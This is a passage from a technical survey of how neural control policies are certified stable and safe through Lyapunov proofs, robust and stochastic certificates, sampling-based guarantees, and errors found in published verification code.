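Their first experiments use policies already trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. In the Gymnasium pendulum task, the motor is too weak to raise the pendulum directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth first. With M = 15, the relaxed condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for all three policies. On the DeepMind Control Suite's cart-pole swing-up task, with M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 sampled states for SAC and TD-MPC. The PPO policy failed to stabilise the cart-pole from some starting states.

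Unlike earlier one-step certificates, these results cover the whole swing-up, but they are tests, not proofs. Training and testing also excluded a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole.

The formal proofs come from a second set of experiments, in which Long and colleagues trained new policies together with V rather than starting from reward-trained ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked the relaxed condition. Long and colleagues fixed the weights in advance because proofs with learned weights took too much computation. The table gives the volumes of the certified regions.

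| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Gain from M = 1 to M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 109% |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 10% |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 | 10% |

Larger M made verification slower because the program has to bound several future states at once. The gain on the pendulum is large, but the region still fills only 16% of its box. Shi and colleagues used a one-step condition, also with a generous torque limit, and certified 88% of a box of the same size, so the training method can matter more than the number of steps.

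Under the relaxed condition, the certified region S, where V is at most ρ, lies in the region of attraction but is no longer invariant. In the two-variable example, the trajectory from (0, 1) leaves the set V ≤ 1 and returns one step later. Such a certificate therefore does not guarantee that the state avoids hazards just outside S.

With two steps and constant weights that average 1, this is easy to repair. The function W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x⁺) falls at every step, and the states where W ≤ ρ form an invariant set inside S. In an appendix, Long and colleagues propose a different formula, V(x) + bV(x⁺), with b below half the smallest weight. This can fail, as in the example, where b must be below 0.1 and the resulting function rises on the first step from (0, 1). The proof of their convergence theorem does not use this formula.

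### Value functions that certify safety

A value function can also record the worst moment of a trajectory instead of its total cost. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe safety by a function h that is at most zero at safe states, and define V(x) as the highest value of h along the whole trajectory from x. It satisfies

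V(x) = max(h(x), V(x⁺))

so wherever V is at most zero, the trajectory stays safe forever. A neural network solves this equation only approximately, so they prove two simpler conditions at every state where V ≤ 0: that h(x) ≤ 0, and that V(x⁺) ≤ 0. The first makes the region safe and the second makes it invariant.

Discounting causes trouble here too. To make training converge, they use the equation

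V(x) = (1 − g)h(x) + g·max(h(x), V(x⁺))

with g = 0.9. Suppose h is −1 until a collision and 1 from then on. The exact solution k steps before the collision is −1 + 2 × 0.9ᵏ, which is negative for k = 7. The discounted function therefore marks a state as safe seven steps before a collision.

Further training has to remove such errors. After the network has learned the discounted equation, the program runs the usual counterexample loop. It first uses a gradient search along the boundary of the region, then a mixed-integer solver once that search finds nothing more. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region, sometimes to nothing, so the program also rewards the network for including safe states that enter the region in one step.

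The method produced a verified value function for each of the nine tasks in the paper's own benchmark, Cersyve-9. The third column gives an estimate, from sampled 100-step trajectories, of how much of the policy's true safe region the proof covers.

| Task | Variables | Safe states covered | Time for the final proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 94% | 0.5 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 3.9 s |
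| Unicycle | 3 | 91% | 11.6 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75% | 1.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 91% | 2.9 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 40% | 171.5 s |
| Point mass | 4 | 59% | 48.2 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 5.5 s |
| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 311.9 s |

Only the robot dog has a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The other eight systems use linear policies that Yang, Hu and colleagues designed. For the dog, the proof applies to a neural network, fitted to data, that models the whole closed loop. An earlier, unverified value function for the same robot marked a starting state as safe although the trajectory from it ended in a collision. The verified value function correctly excludes that state.

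None of these proofs shows that the policy reaches its target. For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, the policy u = −x leaves every state where it is, so a non-zero state never gets closer to zero. Yet if the safe states are those between −1 and 1, this policy satisfies both conditions on the entire safe set. It is also the optimal policy at g = 1/3. A designer who needs the policy both to stay safe and to reach its target has to prove both. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) does this with a sequence of certificates that together show that an agent achieves its goals and avoids unsafe behaviour.

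## Proofs that allow for disturbance, noise and an uncertain model

The certificates so far assume that the closed loop follows its equations exactly. They cover a single push to another state in the region, but not a steady wind, which keeps acting during recovery. Sensor errors, random noise and errors in the model also persist. A proof that covers any of these needs an extra term in the equations and some limit on that term.

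### A disturbance that never stops

Add a disturbance d to the one-variable closed loop:

x′ = −x + x³ + d

Let d vary over time in any way, as long as it stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The worst d always pushes away from zero, so with V = x²

V′ ≤ −2|x|(|x| − |x|³ − 0.2)

The right-hand side is negative when |x| is between about 0.209 and 0.879, so every trajectory that starts within 0.879 of the target approaches the interval from −0.209 to 0.209 and cannot leave it once inside. No proof could improve either bound, because a constant d of 0.2 holds the state at 0.209 and drives any state above 0.879 to infinity.

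The certified region shrinks as the bound on d grows, and the state ends up less close to the target.

| Largest disturbance | The state ends up within | from every start within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.946 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.879 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 | 0.786 |
| 0.35 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| 0.38 | 0.523 | 0.630 |
| above 0.385 | no such region | |

The last row follows because the net pull towards zero, |x| − |x|³, is at most 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. A stronger constant push carries the state to infinity even when it starts at the target.

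The *robust region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target set under every disturbance in the perturbation set. The target set usually has to be larger than a point. For the bound of 0.2, the target set is the interval from −0.209 to 0.209, and the robust region is (−0.879, 0.879).

A closed loop is *input-to-state stable* if a single bound on its distance from the target holds for disturbances of every size. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. The second depends only on the largest disturbance so far and is small when that disturbance is small. If the disturbance dies away, the state converges to the target.

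The policy u = −2x − x³ from the first section gives the same plant this property. Its closed loop is x′ = −x + d, and

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + max |d|

holds for any start and any bounded disturbance. The policy u = −2x has the property only locally, for small enough starts and disturbances.

### Sensor errors and model errors

A sensor error reaches the plant through the policy. If the sensor reads x + e, the policy u = −2x applies −2x − 2e, so a sensor error of up to 0.1 has the same effect as a disturbance of up to 0.2. A policy that reacts more strongly to the state also amplifies sensor errors more.

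A model error can be treated as a disturbance too, and it pays to describe it precisely. Suppose the coefficient of x³ is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of exactly 1. The error in x′ is then at most 0.2|x|³. One could round this up to 0.2 for all states within 1 of the target and use the table, which gives a region of 0.879 and convergence to within 0.209. Keeping the factor |x|³ gives

V′ ≤ −2x²(1 − 1.2x²)

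so every state within 0.913 of the target converges to it exactly. The cruder bound loses part of the region and exact convergence as well.

### Robust Lyapunov functions from Lipschitz networks

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use bounds that can depend on the state in this way. They train neural policies for systems with two to eight variables. Their closed loop is x′ = f(x, π(x)) + Gd, where the matrix G determines which variables the disturbance affects and the size of d is at most ε(x). The verifier has to prove

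∇V · f + ‖∇V G‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

at every state of the region that is at least a distance μ from the target, where ω is positive away from the target. The second term on the left is the most that any permitted disturbance can add to V′.

V then keeps falling until the state enters the ball of radius μ around the target. The state may later leave the ball, but it cannot leave the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball. For example, if V = x² + 5y², that set extends up to √5 (about 2.24) times as far from the target as the ball does. Control theorists call this guarantee *uniform ultimate boundedness*.

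A *Lipschitz network* has a built-in limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Wei and colleagues use such networks for both the policy and V. For a smooth V, the limit also bounds the second and third derivatives, so the verifier can approximate V on a box from its value and slope at the centre, with a known maximum error. Halving the box's width divides this error by four, compared with two for a bound that uses only the value at the centre. In the worst case with eight variables, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of boxes by 16 instead of 256.

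The table gives the invariant region's size as a share of the box of states. The times are for proving the decrease condition on a graphics processor, and the ranges cover different sizes of V.

| System | Variables | Disturbance | Share of box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | torque up to 0.1 N m, plus friction | 72–75% | under 1 s |
| Path following | 2 | turning rate up to 0.1 per second | 62–64% | 2 s |
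| Third-order system | 3 | up to 0.1 on one variable | 40–42% | 1–2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction of about 0.02 N | 5.4% | 13–78 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | sideways acceleration up to 0.003 m/s² | – | 8 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force up to 0.025 N | – | 9.5 h |

For comparison, the region of a linear-quadratic regulator fills 23% of the pendulum's box and 0.2% of the cart-pole's. dReal did not finish the decrease check for any of the three largest systems within its time limit of four to twelve hours.

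The disturbances in the larger systems are very small. The quadrotor's wind is about 0.03% of the acceleration due to gravity, and the force on the robot arm, whose links weigh 4 kg in total, is about the weight of 2.5 grams. Wei and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover sensor noise, which they leave to filters. The cart-pole's policy may change its force by up to 84 N per unit change in the state, so a sensor error of 0.01 could change the force by up to 0.84 N, about 40 times the friction that the proof allows for.

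The verifier also has a numerical tolerance and reports success once its upper and lower bounds on the worst case are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the three largest systems, the condition requires a decrease near the target that is smaller than this tolerance, so a check that ended this way would not rule out a tiny increase in V there.

### Parameters that change at every step

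An uncertain parameter may have one fixed but unknown value, or it may change while the system runs. The second case is harder to certify, because the parameter can take its worst value at each moment. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) covers this case for systems of the form x⁺ = f(x, w), where w can take any value in a set W at every step. The paper's *safe robust domain of attraction* contains the states from which every possible trajectory stays in a given safe set and converges to the target set.

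With a disturbance, each state has a set of possible successors, so Serry and colleagues extend Zubov's equation to a function that assigns a value to a set of states. Their network takes a description of the set as input, such as the centre and half-widths of a box. The training values come from simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences per state. α,β-CROWN then checks the decrease condition for all states x and disturbances w together.

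The method was tested on three two-variable systems and one three-variable system. In all four, the neural network is the Lyapunov function, not the policy.

- A model of two connected power generators has a damping coefficient between 0.25 and 0.75 and must avoid two discs in its state space.
- A pinned rod with three state variables has a pin that may sit up to 4% of the rod's length from its nominal position.
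- A system with rational equations has a parameter that varies by up to 0.15 either way.
- The fourth system is x⁺ = (cos r² − wr²)x, where r is the distance from the origin and w is between 1 and 2.

One can work out the robust region of the last system by hand, ignoring its safety constraint. The state gets closer to the origin whenever the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1. The worst case is w = 2, which gives a robust region that is a disc of radius 0.914, compared with 1.009 if w stays at 1.5. The simple quadratic certificate that Serry and colleagues start from covers a disc of radius 0.67.

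For three of the systems, including the generators and the rod, they also trained networks with w fixed at the middle of its range. Those networks certified larger regions when w stayed at that value. When w could take any value in its range, the fixed-w networks produced no certificate for the generators or the rod. The networks trained with the disturbance then gave the largest certified regions on all three systems, and quadratic functions still certified ellipses and ellipsoids. So a neural V that closely fits the nominal system can be less robust to disturbance than a cruder one.

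### Random noise and supermartingales

Random noise is usually modelled as Gaussian, which has no largest value, so a worst-case proof cannot cover it and the guarantee has to be a probability. The standard tool is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected future value is never above its current value. A gambler's money is an example if every game is fair or unfavourable. A gambler who starts with 20 coins and cannot borrow reaches 100 with probability at most 1/5, since otherwise their expected holdings would exceed 20.

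The same argument applies to a non-negative function V of the state. If V never rises on average while it is below c, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most V(x₀)/c, where x₀ is the starting state. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) use this bound in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* to certify *p-regions of attraction*, which contain the states that converge to the target with probability at least p. If V falls on average everywhere below c except at the target, the state stays where V is below c and converges to the target with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c.

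Suppose the one-variable closed loop also receives random pushes whose strength is half the distance from the target:

dx = (−x + x³) dt + 0.5x dB

where B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise. With V = x², the noise adds 0.25x² to the average rate of change, which becomes

−2x²(0.875 − x²)

so the argument works with c = 0.875. In one dimension one can also calculate the exact probability of convergence.

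| Start | Certified probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.897 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.991 |
| 0.8 | 0.269 | 0.824 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.534 |

The certificate is correct but very pessimistic, because x² is a poor measure of the risk of escape. Using the exact escape probability as V would make the bound exact. The last row shows that noise can also help. Without noise, a state that starts at 1 stays there, but with noise it has a slightly better than even chance of converging.

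Su and colleagues ran their experiment on the Van der Pol system from earlier, with no policy and with noise of strength 0.5 times each variable. They verified their neural V with dReal, and it covered a larger region than a sum-of-squares or a quadratic function. The neural V fails near the target, so they switch to the quadratic function there. The final bound is the probability of reaching the inner region times the probability of converging from there.

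A heatmap shows the combined probabilities, but explicit numbers can be calculated from the quadratic certificate by itself, V = 2.2439x² − 1.561xy + 1.4634y² with c = 2.3151. It guarantees convergence with probability at least 76% from (0.5, 0) but only 3% from (1, 0). In simulations from a state beyond the noise-free boundary, more than 10% of 10,000 trajectories converged.

The method requires the noise to vanish at the target, which rules out steady background noise. If the noise in the one-variable example had constant strength, however weak, the state would eventually escape with probability 1. Escape might take an extremely long time, so a useful guarantee would have to cover a limited period. Su and colleagues also credit earlier work with proving that learned policies in noisy discrete-time systems converge with probability 1.

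### Certificates from data

All these proofs start from known equations, apart from a bounded error. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, start from measurements instead. They assume that the plant has the form

x′ = A Z(x, u)

where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. For the one-variable plant, Z could be the list x, x³, u, and A would contain their three coefficients. The list may include functions that the plant does not need, but it must not omit any that it does.

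Each sample from an experiment records the state, the action and the state's rate of change at one moment. Simple linear algebra recovers A if the measurements are exact and the samples vary enough to separate the effects of all the functions in Z. Hu and colleagues then train a policy and V together on the recovered model and verify them with dReal. They did this for two systems with three variables each: the chaotic Lorenz system with a control input, using 300 samples, and a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, using 50.

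If the measured rates of change contain errors, many matrices A fit the data. Hu and colleagues assume a known bound on the total error across all samples and require V to fall for every matrix that the bound permits. They can't check these matrices one by one, so they bound the effect of the unknown error with the inequality

2ab ≤ αa² + b²/α

where a depends on the size of the error and the slope of V, and b on how informative the data are. The program chooses the positive number α during training. In this way they certified a policy for a pendulum from 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate.

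The bound on the total error grows with the number of samples, so extra data can make the proof harder. For the pendulum, the proof still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

Hu and colleagues allow for noise only in the data. Once the policy is running, they assume that the plant has no disturbance and that the policy reads the true state. Near the target, their argument for convergence also needs an upper limit on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics. They use the largest value among densely sampled states, so this step is not fully proven (the next section covers what samples can establish). If the true curvature is higher somewhere between the samples, the argument may fail.

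### Policies whose weights keep changing

None of these perturbation sets includes changes to the policy's weights, although many neural policies receive further training after deployment. Rerunning the whole proof after an update is safest, but a robust certificate can sometimes make this unnecessary.

Wei and colleagues point out that one can treat a bounded model error as a disturbance, and the same reasoning works for a change of policy. In the one-variable example, the disturbance enters the plant the same way as the action, so the certificate for disturbances of up to 0.2 also covers any new policy whose action differs from −2x by at most 0.2 at every state within 0.879 of the target. If training changes the policy to u = −kx, this condition holds for k between about 1.773 and 2.227. If k drops to 1, the closed loop becomes x′ = x³, and the state diverges from every starting point except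 zero. A small change in a network's weights can have a large effect on its actions, so a verifier has to bound the difference between the two policies' actions over the whole region rather than rely on the size of the weight change.

This uses up part of the allowance for other disturbances. If the new policy differs by up to 0.15, only 0.05 remains for the wind.

Updating a policy during operation can also cause problems, because two policies can each have a valid certificate and still fail when the system alternates between them. Take the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u₁, y⁺ = 0.5y + u₂. The first policy applies u₁ = 2y and u₂ = 0, and the second applies u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2x. Under either policy alone, every trajectory converges to zero. But if the system alternates between them at each step, starting with the first, the state goes from (0, 1) to (1, 4.25) after two steps and about (4.5, 19.1) after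 four, and it keeps growing.

One remedy is to find a single V that decreases under every policy training might produce, just as Serry and colleagues require a decrease for every value of w. Another is to change the policy only when the state lies in the new policy's certified region, and then keep that policy until the state is close to the target.

A full treatment would add the policy's weights to the state and model how training changes them, but this is far out of reach. The proof for Wei and colleagues' robot arm took 9.5 hours with eight state variables, and including the weights would add about 400 more, even though the policy has only 32 hidden units.

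### Situations and adversaries outside the bounds

A perturbation set can only contain what someone thought to include, and even an included change can hide a wrong objective. Recall the policy from the first section that steers to a marker instead of to zero. If the marker moves from 0 to 0.1, the change in the policy's action stays below 0.16 throughout the certified region, so the certificate for disturbances of up to 0.2 still applies. It correctly guarantees that the state ends up within 0.209 of zero, although the policy is heading for the marker. If the marker moves to ½, the change exceeds 0.2 and the certificate no longer applies. Nothing in the certificate would alert an operator to either change, because the model has no marker. (A later section deals with the more general doubt about whether any model is adequate.)

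A proof that covers every disturbance within a bound also covers a hostile opponent who stays within that bound. The proof for disturbances of up to 0.2 holds even if someone who knows the policy and sees the state picks the worst disturbance at every moment. A proof that assumes random noise doesn't give this guarantee, because an opponent need not follow the assumed probabilities.

An opponent who can push harder may still need time to force the state out of the region. A constant push of 0.5 takes about 4.7 units of time to move the state from zero to the region's edge at 0.879. If the push stops before then, and later disturbances stay within 0.2, the state returns to within 0.209 of the target. This time limit doesn't apply to an opponent who can rewrite the policy's weights or replace its sensor readings with arbitrary values, because the policy itself can then push the state out of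 the region.

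## What sampling and attack searches show where proofs are out of reach

In the proofs covered so far, the largest systems with a neural policy had eight state variables. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) reached ten in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. In under ten minutes, they trained a policy for a quadrotor and verified a ten-dimensional box in which neighbouring trajectories move closer together. Li and colleagues' largest quadrotor has twelve variables, and they could not prove anything about it. For systems of that size, engineers use two weaker tests instead.

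### Simulating trajectories and searching for violations

The *trajectory test* picks random starting states in the claimed region, simulates the closed loop from each, and checks that the state reaches the target. A single trajectory that ends up elsewhere refutes the claim. If all of them converge, the test gives a statistical upper bound on the share of starting states that fail, but it doesn't prove that any particular untested state converges.

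The *attack search* looks for a state where V does not fall. Li and colleagues score each state by the smallest of three numbers: how fast V rises there, how far V is above the lower threshold c₁, and how far V is below the upper threshold c₂. A positive score means that V rises at a state where the certificate requires it to fall. The program starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one a short step in the direction that raises the score fastest, a method called projected gradient descent. One positive score refutes the certificate. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because nobody knows how likely it was to find an existing violation.

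A system can pass either test and fail the other. Take the earlier system x′ = −x + 4y, y′ = −y with V = x² + y². Every trajectory converges, yet V rises at a third of all states. Now take

x′ = −x(x − ½)²

With V = x², the rate of change is V′ = −2x²(x − ½)², which is negative everywhere except at 0 and ½. Random states between −1 and 1 will practically never hit ½ exactly, so V falls at every sample. An attack search would converge to ½ but never find V rising. But trajectories that start above ½ never get below it, so a quarter of starts never reach the target. A few dozen simulated trajectories would almost certainly reveal this.

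### The twelve-variable quadrotor

Li and colleagues trained V at length on counterexamples for their twelve-variable quadrotor. They then simulated over a million trajectories from the claimed region, and all of them converged. But longer attack searches with more restarts often still found states that violated the decrease condition.

These findings are compatible. As in the linear example above, a violation shows a flaw in V, but the trajectory through the violating state may still converge. Alternatively, some starts may fail but be too rare for a million samples to find. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

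It makes sense that only the longer searches found violations. Training had used the same kind of search to find and remove counterexamples, so the remaining violations were mostly ones that a short search misses. A test no stronger than the search used in training is therefore weak evidence that no violations remain.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, show that networks can contain violations that such searches miss. They trained image-style classifiers to give a wrong answer, by a small margin, on a few chosen inputs and to resist attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted error that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. Because they planted the errors, and did so in classifiers rather than control policies, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces violations that searches miss.

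### What a million clean runs establish

If a fraction p of starts fail, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, and that bound is very close to 3/N. A million runs without a failure therefore limit the failure rate to about 3 in a million. The same rule applies to sampled states. Long and colleagues' relaxed condition held at a million random cart-pole states, so with 95% confidence it fails at no more than about 3 in a million of the states in the region they sampled.

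When there are many variables, a failure zone that fills a small share of the domain's volume can still be wide. The table assumes that the domain is a box, the samples are uniform, and the failure zone is a smaller box of the same shape.

| Variables | Share of domain filled by a zone one tenth as wide | Expected hits in a million samples | Width of a zone that fills 3 millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
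| 2 | 10⁻² | 10,000 | 0.17% of the domain's width |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 12% |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 | 35% |

With twelve variables, a million samples would almost surely miss a zone one tenth as wide as the domain in every direction. A 95% chance of hitting it would take about 3 trillion samples. A million samples could also miss a zone a third as wide as the domain.

Li and colleagues ran into this when they measured the volume of the small zone around the target that their checks leave out. For each of three systems with six variables, they drew 50 million random states. None landed in the zone, so they list its volume as zero. But the zone is not empty, and every trajectory that converges ends up in it.

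A trajectory includes many states rather than one, so a trajectory test can detect even a very small bad region if many trajectories pass through it. The test can still miss failures that occur only from a small set of initial states.

An attack search can do much better than random sampling if the score rises towards the violation from far away. Suppose the zone is one tenth as wide as the domain in each of twelve dimensions, and the search reaches it from any starting point in a surrounding box half as wide as the domain. That box fills 1/4,096 of the domain, so about 12,300 restarts give a 95% chance of success. If the score is flat outside the zone, the search has no advantage over random sampling.

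The bound of 3 in a million also depends on how the starts were chosen. A policy that fails only from the position where its operators usually park the machine may pass a million uniformly random tests and still fail on most starts in actual use.

### Estimating the worst case with extreme value theory

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates the largest value of V′ in a region, excluding a neighbourhood of the target that needs a separate proof. If the true maximum is negative, V is a valid certificate for the region. The paper adapts the method hydrologists use to estimate the worst possible flood, which is to fit a distribution to each year's highest water level.

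Their program starts many searches at random states. Each search climbs towards larger values of V′, with some random noise added at every step, and records the value where it stops. The program divides the searches into blocks, keeps the largest value from each block, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The distribution has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a highest possible value,

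z = μ − σ/ξ

which serves as the estimate of the true maximum. Resampling the block maxima gives an upper confidence bound on z. The program accepts the region if this bound is below zero and the fitted distribution matches the data well enough. It then repeats the procedure to find the largest region it can accept.

The confidence level depends on three assumptions: the searches have run long enough to settle into their long-run distribution, the blocks are large, and V′ has isolated peaks rather than plateaus. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs generally can't confirm the first, and they call their certificate conditional. If no search visits the highest peak, the program fits the distribution to a lower one, and a stated confidence of 99% doesn't account for that error.

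The SCORE paper reports a test on the Van der Pol system run backwards in time. With a polynomial V, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction, and SCORE accepted 83% at a confidence level of 99%. With the paper's own, simpler V, SCORE accepted only 37%.

They also compared how many variables each method could handle within ten minutes.

| Method | Variables |
|---|---|
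| Satisfiability solver, two more complex neural forms of V | 2 |
| Satisfiability solver, simple neural V | 10 |
| Sum-of-squares programming | 20 |
| SCORE, nominal confidence 99.99% | 500 |

The comparison leaves out α,β-CROWN. Zanotta and colleagues built the 500-variable system to be stable. It is linear and has no neural policy, so ordinary linear algebra can prove its stability exactly. The test therefore shows that the program can run at this size, but not how often it would accept an invalid V.

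The confidence level may be unreliable in high dimensions because a tiny error in the fitted shape parameter ξ can greatly change the estimated maximum. For an ordinary rounded peak and N variables, the theory gives ξ = −2/N, which is −1 with two variables but −0.004 with 500. At −0.004, the estimated maximum lies 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.002 instead, the estimate would be 500σ above μ.

### Scenario and conformal guarantees

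The *scenario approach* fits a certificate to random samples and then bounds how often it fails elsewhere. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use it for systems with random noise. They train a neural V in the usual way, freeze all but its last layer, and choose the last layer's weights so that every condition holds at all N sampled states. If the last layer has d weights, the conditions fail on at most a fraction ε of the states, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as

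N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula. With a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε was between about 0.00006 and 0.00013 on the test systems, and the ten-variable system took 94 seconds. For a five-variable system, a full proof took 32 hours and the scenario method took 31 seconds.

Kong and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't rule out a small set of violating states. However, ε does not bound the share of trajectories that fail. In the example with the equilibrium at ½, the decrease condition fails at a single state away from the target, and a quarter of all trajectories get stuck.

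Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, sample whole trajectories, so their ε bounds the share of trajectories that fail. They also compared learning a certificate with counting failures. On a two-variable system where all 1,000 sampled trajectories behaved as required, counting took a few seconds and gave a bound of 1.1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. The learned certificates took hours and gave bounds between 2.6% and 4.4%. With a larger unsafe set, which about 1.3% of trajectories entered, counting gave a bound of 3.8% and the certificate 38.7%. The certificates were slower to obtain and weaker as statistical evidence than a count, though a certificate may still help in designing a policy.

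Assuming a known limit on how fast the relevant functions change between samples removes ε. Only the confidence level then remains, according to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). But each sample covers only a small ball around itself, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a grid. A method of this kind that Rickard and colleagues tried needed 257,149 samples for a two-variable motor. For a four-variable system, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

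*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, apply it when the plant's equations are unknown and the designer has only a learned model. They run calibration trajectories and record the model's largest error along each. For a failure probability of 1%, 99 trajectories are enough, and the bound Q is the largest of the 99 errors. The policy must make V fall fast enough under the learned model even if the model is wrong by Q in the worst direction. With probability at least 99%, a new trajectory then converges at the specified rate for a fixed length of time.

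This probability is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 trajectories, about one set in twenty gives a Q that more than 3% of new trajectories exceed. A failure probability of one in a million would require 999,999 calibration trajectories. New trajectories must also be statistically interchangeable with the calibration ones, which is a strong assumption if the policy or its surroundings have changed since calibration. A weighted version relaxes this assumption, but its guarantee weakens as new trajectories differ more from the calibration ones.

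Other groups apply conformal prediction to safe sets. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) use it in *CPED-NCBFs* to check neural barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) describes how to shrink a learned safe set until it meets a chosen probability of safety. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to whole trajectories of a neural policy, with random initial states and disturbances.

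### When a statistical guarantee is enough

It is reasonable to accept statistical guarantees when failures are tolerable and the test conditions match the conditions of use. The trajectory test works on a finished policy of any size and needs only a simulator or the machine itself. It measures convergence directly, so a badly chosen V can't affect the result. If a warehouse robot's motors fail once in 100,000 runs, proving that its policy fails less often than 3 times in a million gains little.

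A failure rate of 3 in a million may be too high for a large fleet or when a failure would be catastrophic. Ten thousand machines that each start 100 times a day make a million starts a day, so that rate would allow three failures a day. A designer who needs a rate below one in a billion has to simulate 3 billion runs without a failure.

*Importance sampling* can reduce this number by drawing more samples where failures seem likely and giving each of those samples a smaller weight. Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and half of the redirected samples land evenly in the failure zone. A thousand samples then estimate the rate to within about 3%, whereas a thousand ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no failures. But the method requires knowing roughly where the failures are. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns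 that it can fail when the redirected samples don't cover the whole failure zone. If there are two equally likely zones and the samples reach only one, the estimate is half the true rate and looks just as precise. Searches for failures are similarly limited because they usually cover only part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

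A low failure rate gives almost no protection against an adversary, who can choose the starting state. Attack searches are more relevant because an adversary would run them too, but the adversary may search for longer or may have trained the policy. Suppose a policy also receives twelve readings from its surroundings, which stay fixed during each run, and heads for a different target only when every reading lies in one particular tenth of its range. A million runs with random readings together have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering this behaviour. If the policy changes abruptly at the edge of the trigger zone, gradients outside the zone won't guide a search towards it either. Whoever trained the policy can trigger the behaviour at will by setting the readings.

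## Errors in published certificates, and the gap between the model and the world

A verifier checks only the condition it is given. People have to choose the domain, write the condition as code, and argue that the condition implies convergence. Published papers have contained mistakes in these steps, which other researchers found by examining the code or the trained policies.

### A proof that skipped almost half the box

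Wu and colleagues intended their stability proof for PVTOL, the six-variable aircraft model, to cover a box in which each variable runs from −1 to 1, except for a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof was meant to include every state in the box with ‖x‖∞ ≥ 0.1, where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the six variables. Yang and colleagues found that the code used the smallest absolute value instead.

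Using the largest value, the check leaves out a cube around the target that fills one millionth of the box. If it uses the smallest value instead, it leaves out every state in which at least one variable is within 0.1 of zero. The remaining states fill 0.9⁶ of the box, or 53%, so the check skipped 47%.

The faulty check skips ordinary states. For example, it skips the state where the aircraft is a little too far to one side but otherwise exactly where it should be, because five of the six variables are zero. The checked states also form 64 separate pieces, one for each combination of signs. An aircraft that overshoots in any variable has to cross unchecked states to reach another piece, and V could rise during the crossing.

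Yang and colleagues could reproduce the published results with the faulty code, but not with the corrected version of 29 December 2023. The original policy may still be stable, but the check had not proved it. The mistake also affects a speed comparison, because Yang and colleagues timed their own verifier on the same reduced region to keep the comparison fair. Neither their 217 seconds nor the earlier program's 1,935 seconds is therefore the time for a full proof.

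### A target at which the policy does not stay

Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the target is an equilibrium, so at the target the policy must output exactly the action that holds the plant there, usually written u*. Li and colleagues found two methods for continuous-time systems that do not meet this requirement.

In the code for "Neural Lyapunov Control" by Chang, Roohi and Gao, the policies for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle both output zero at the target. Zero is correct for the upright pendulum, but a vehicle that is exactly on a curved path must still keep its wheels turned, because with zero steering it drives straight off the path.

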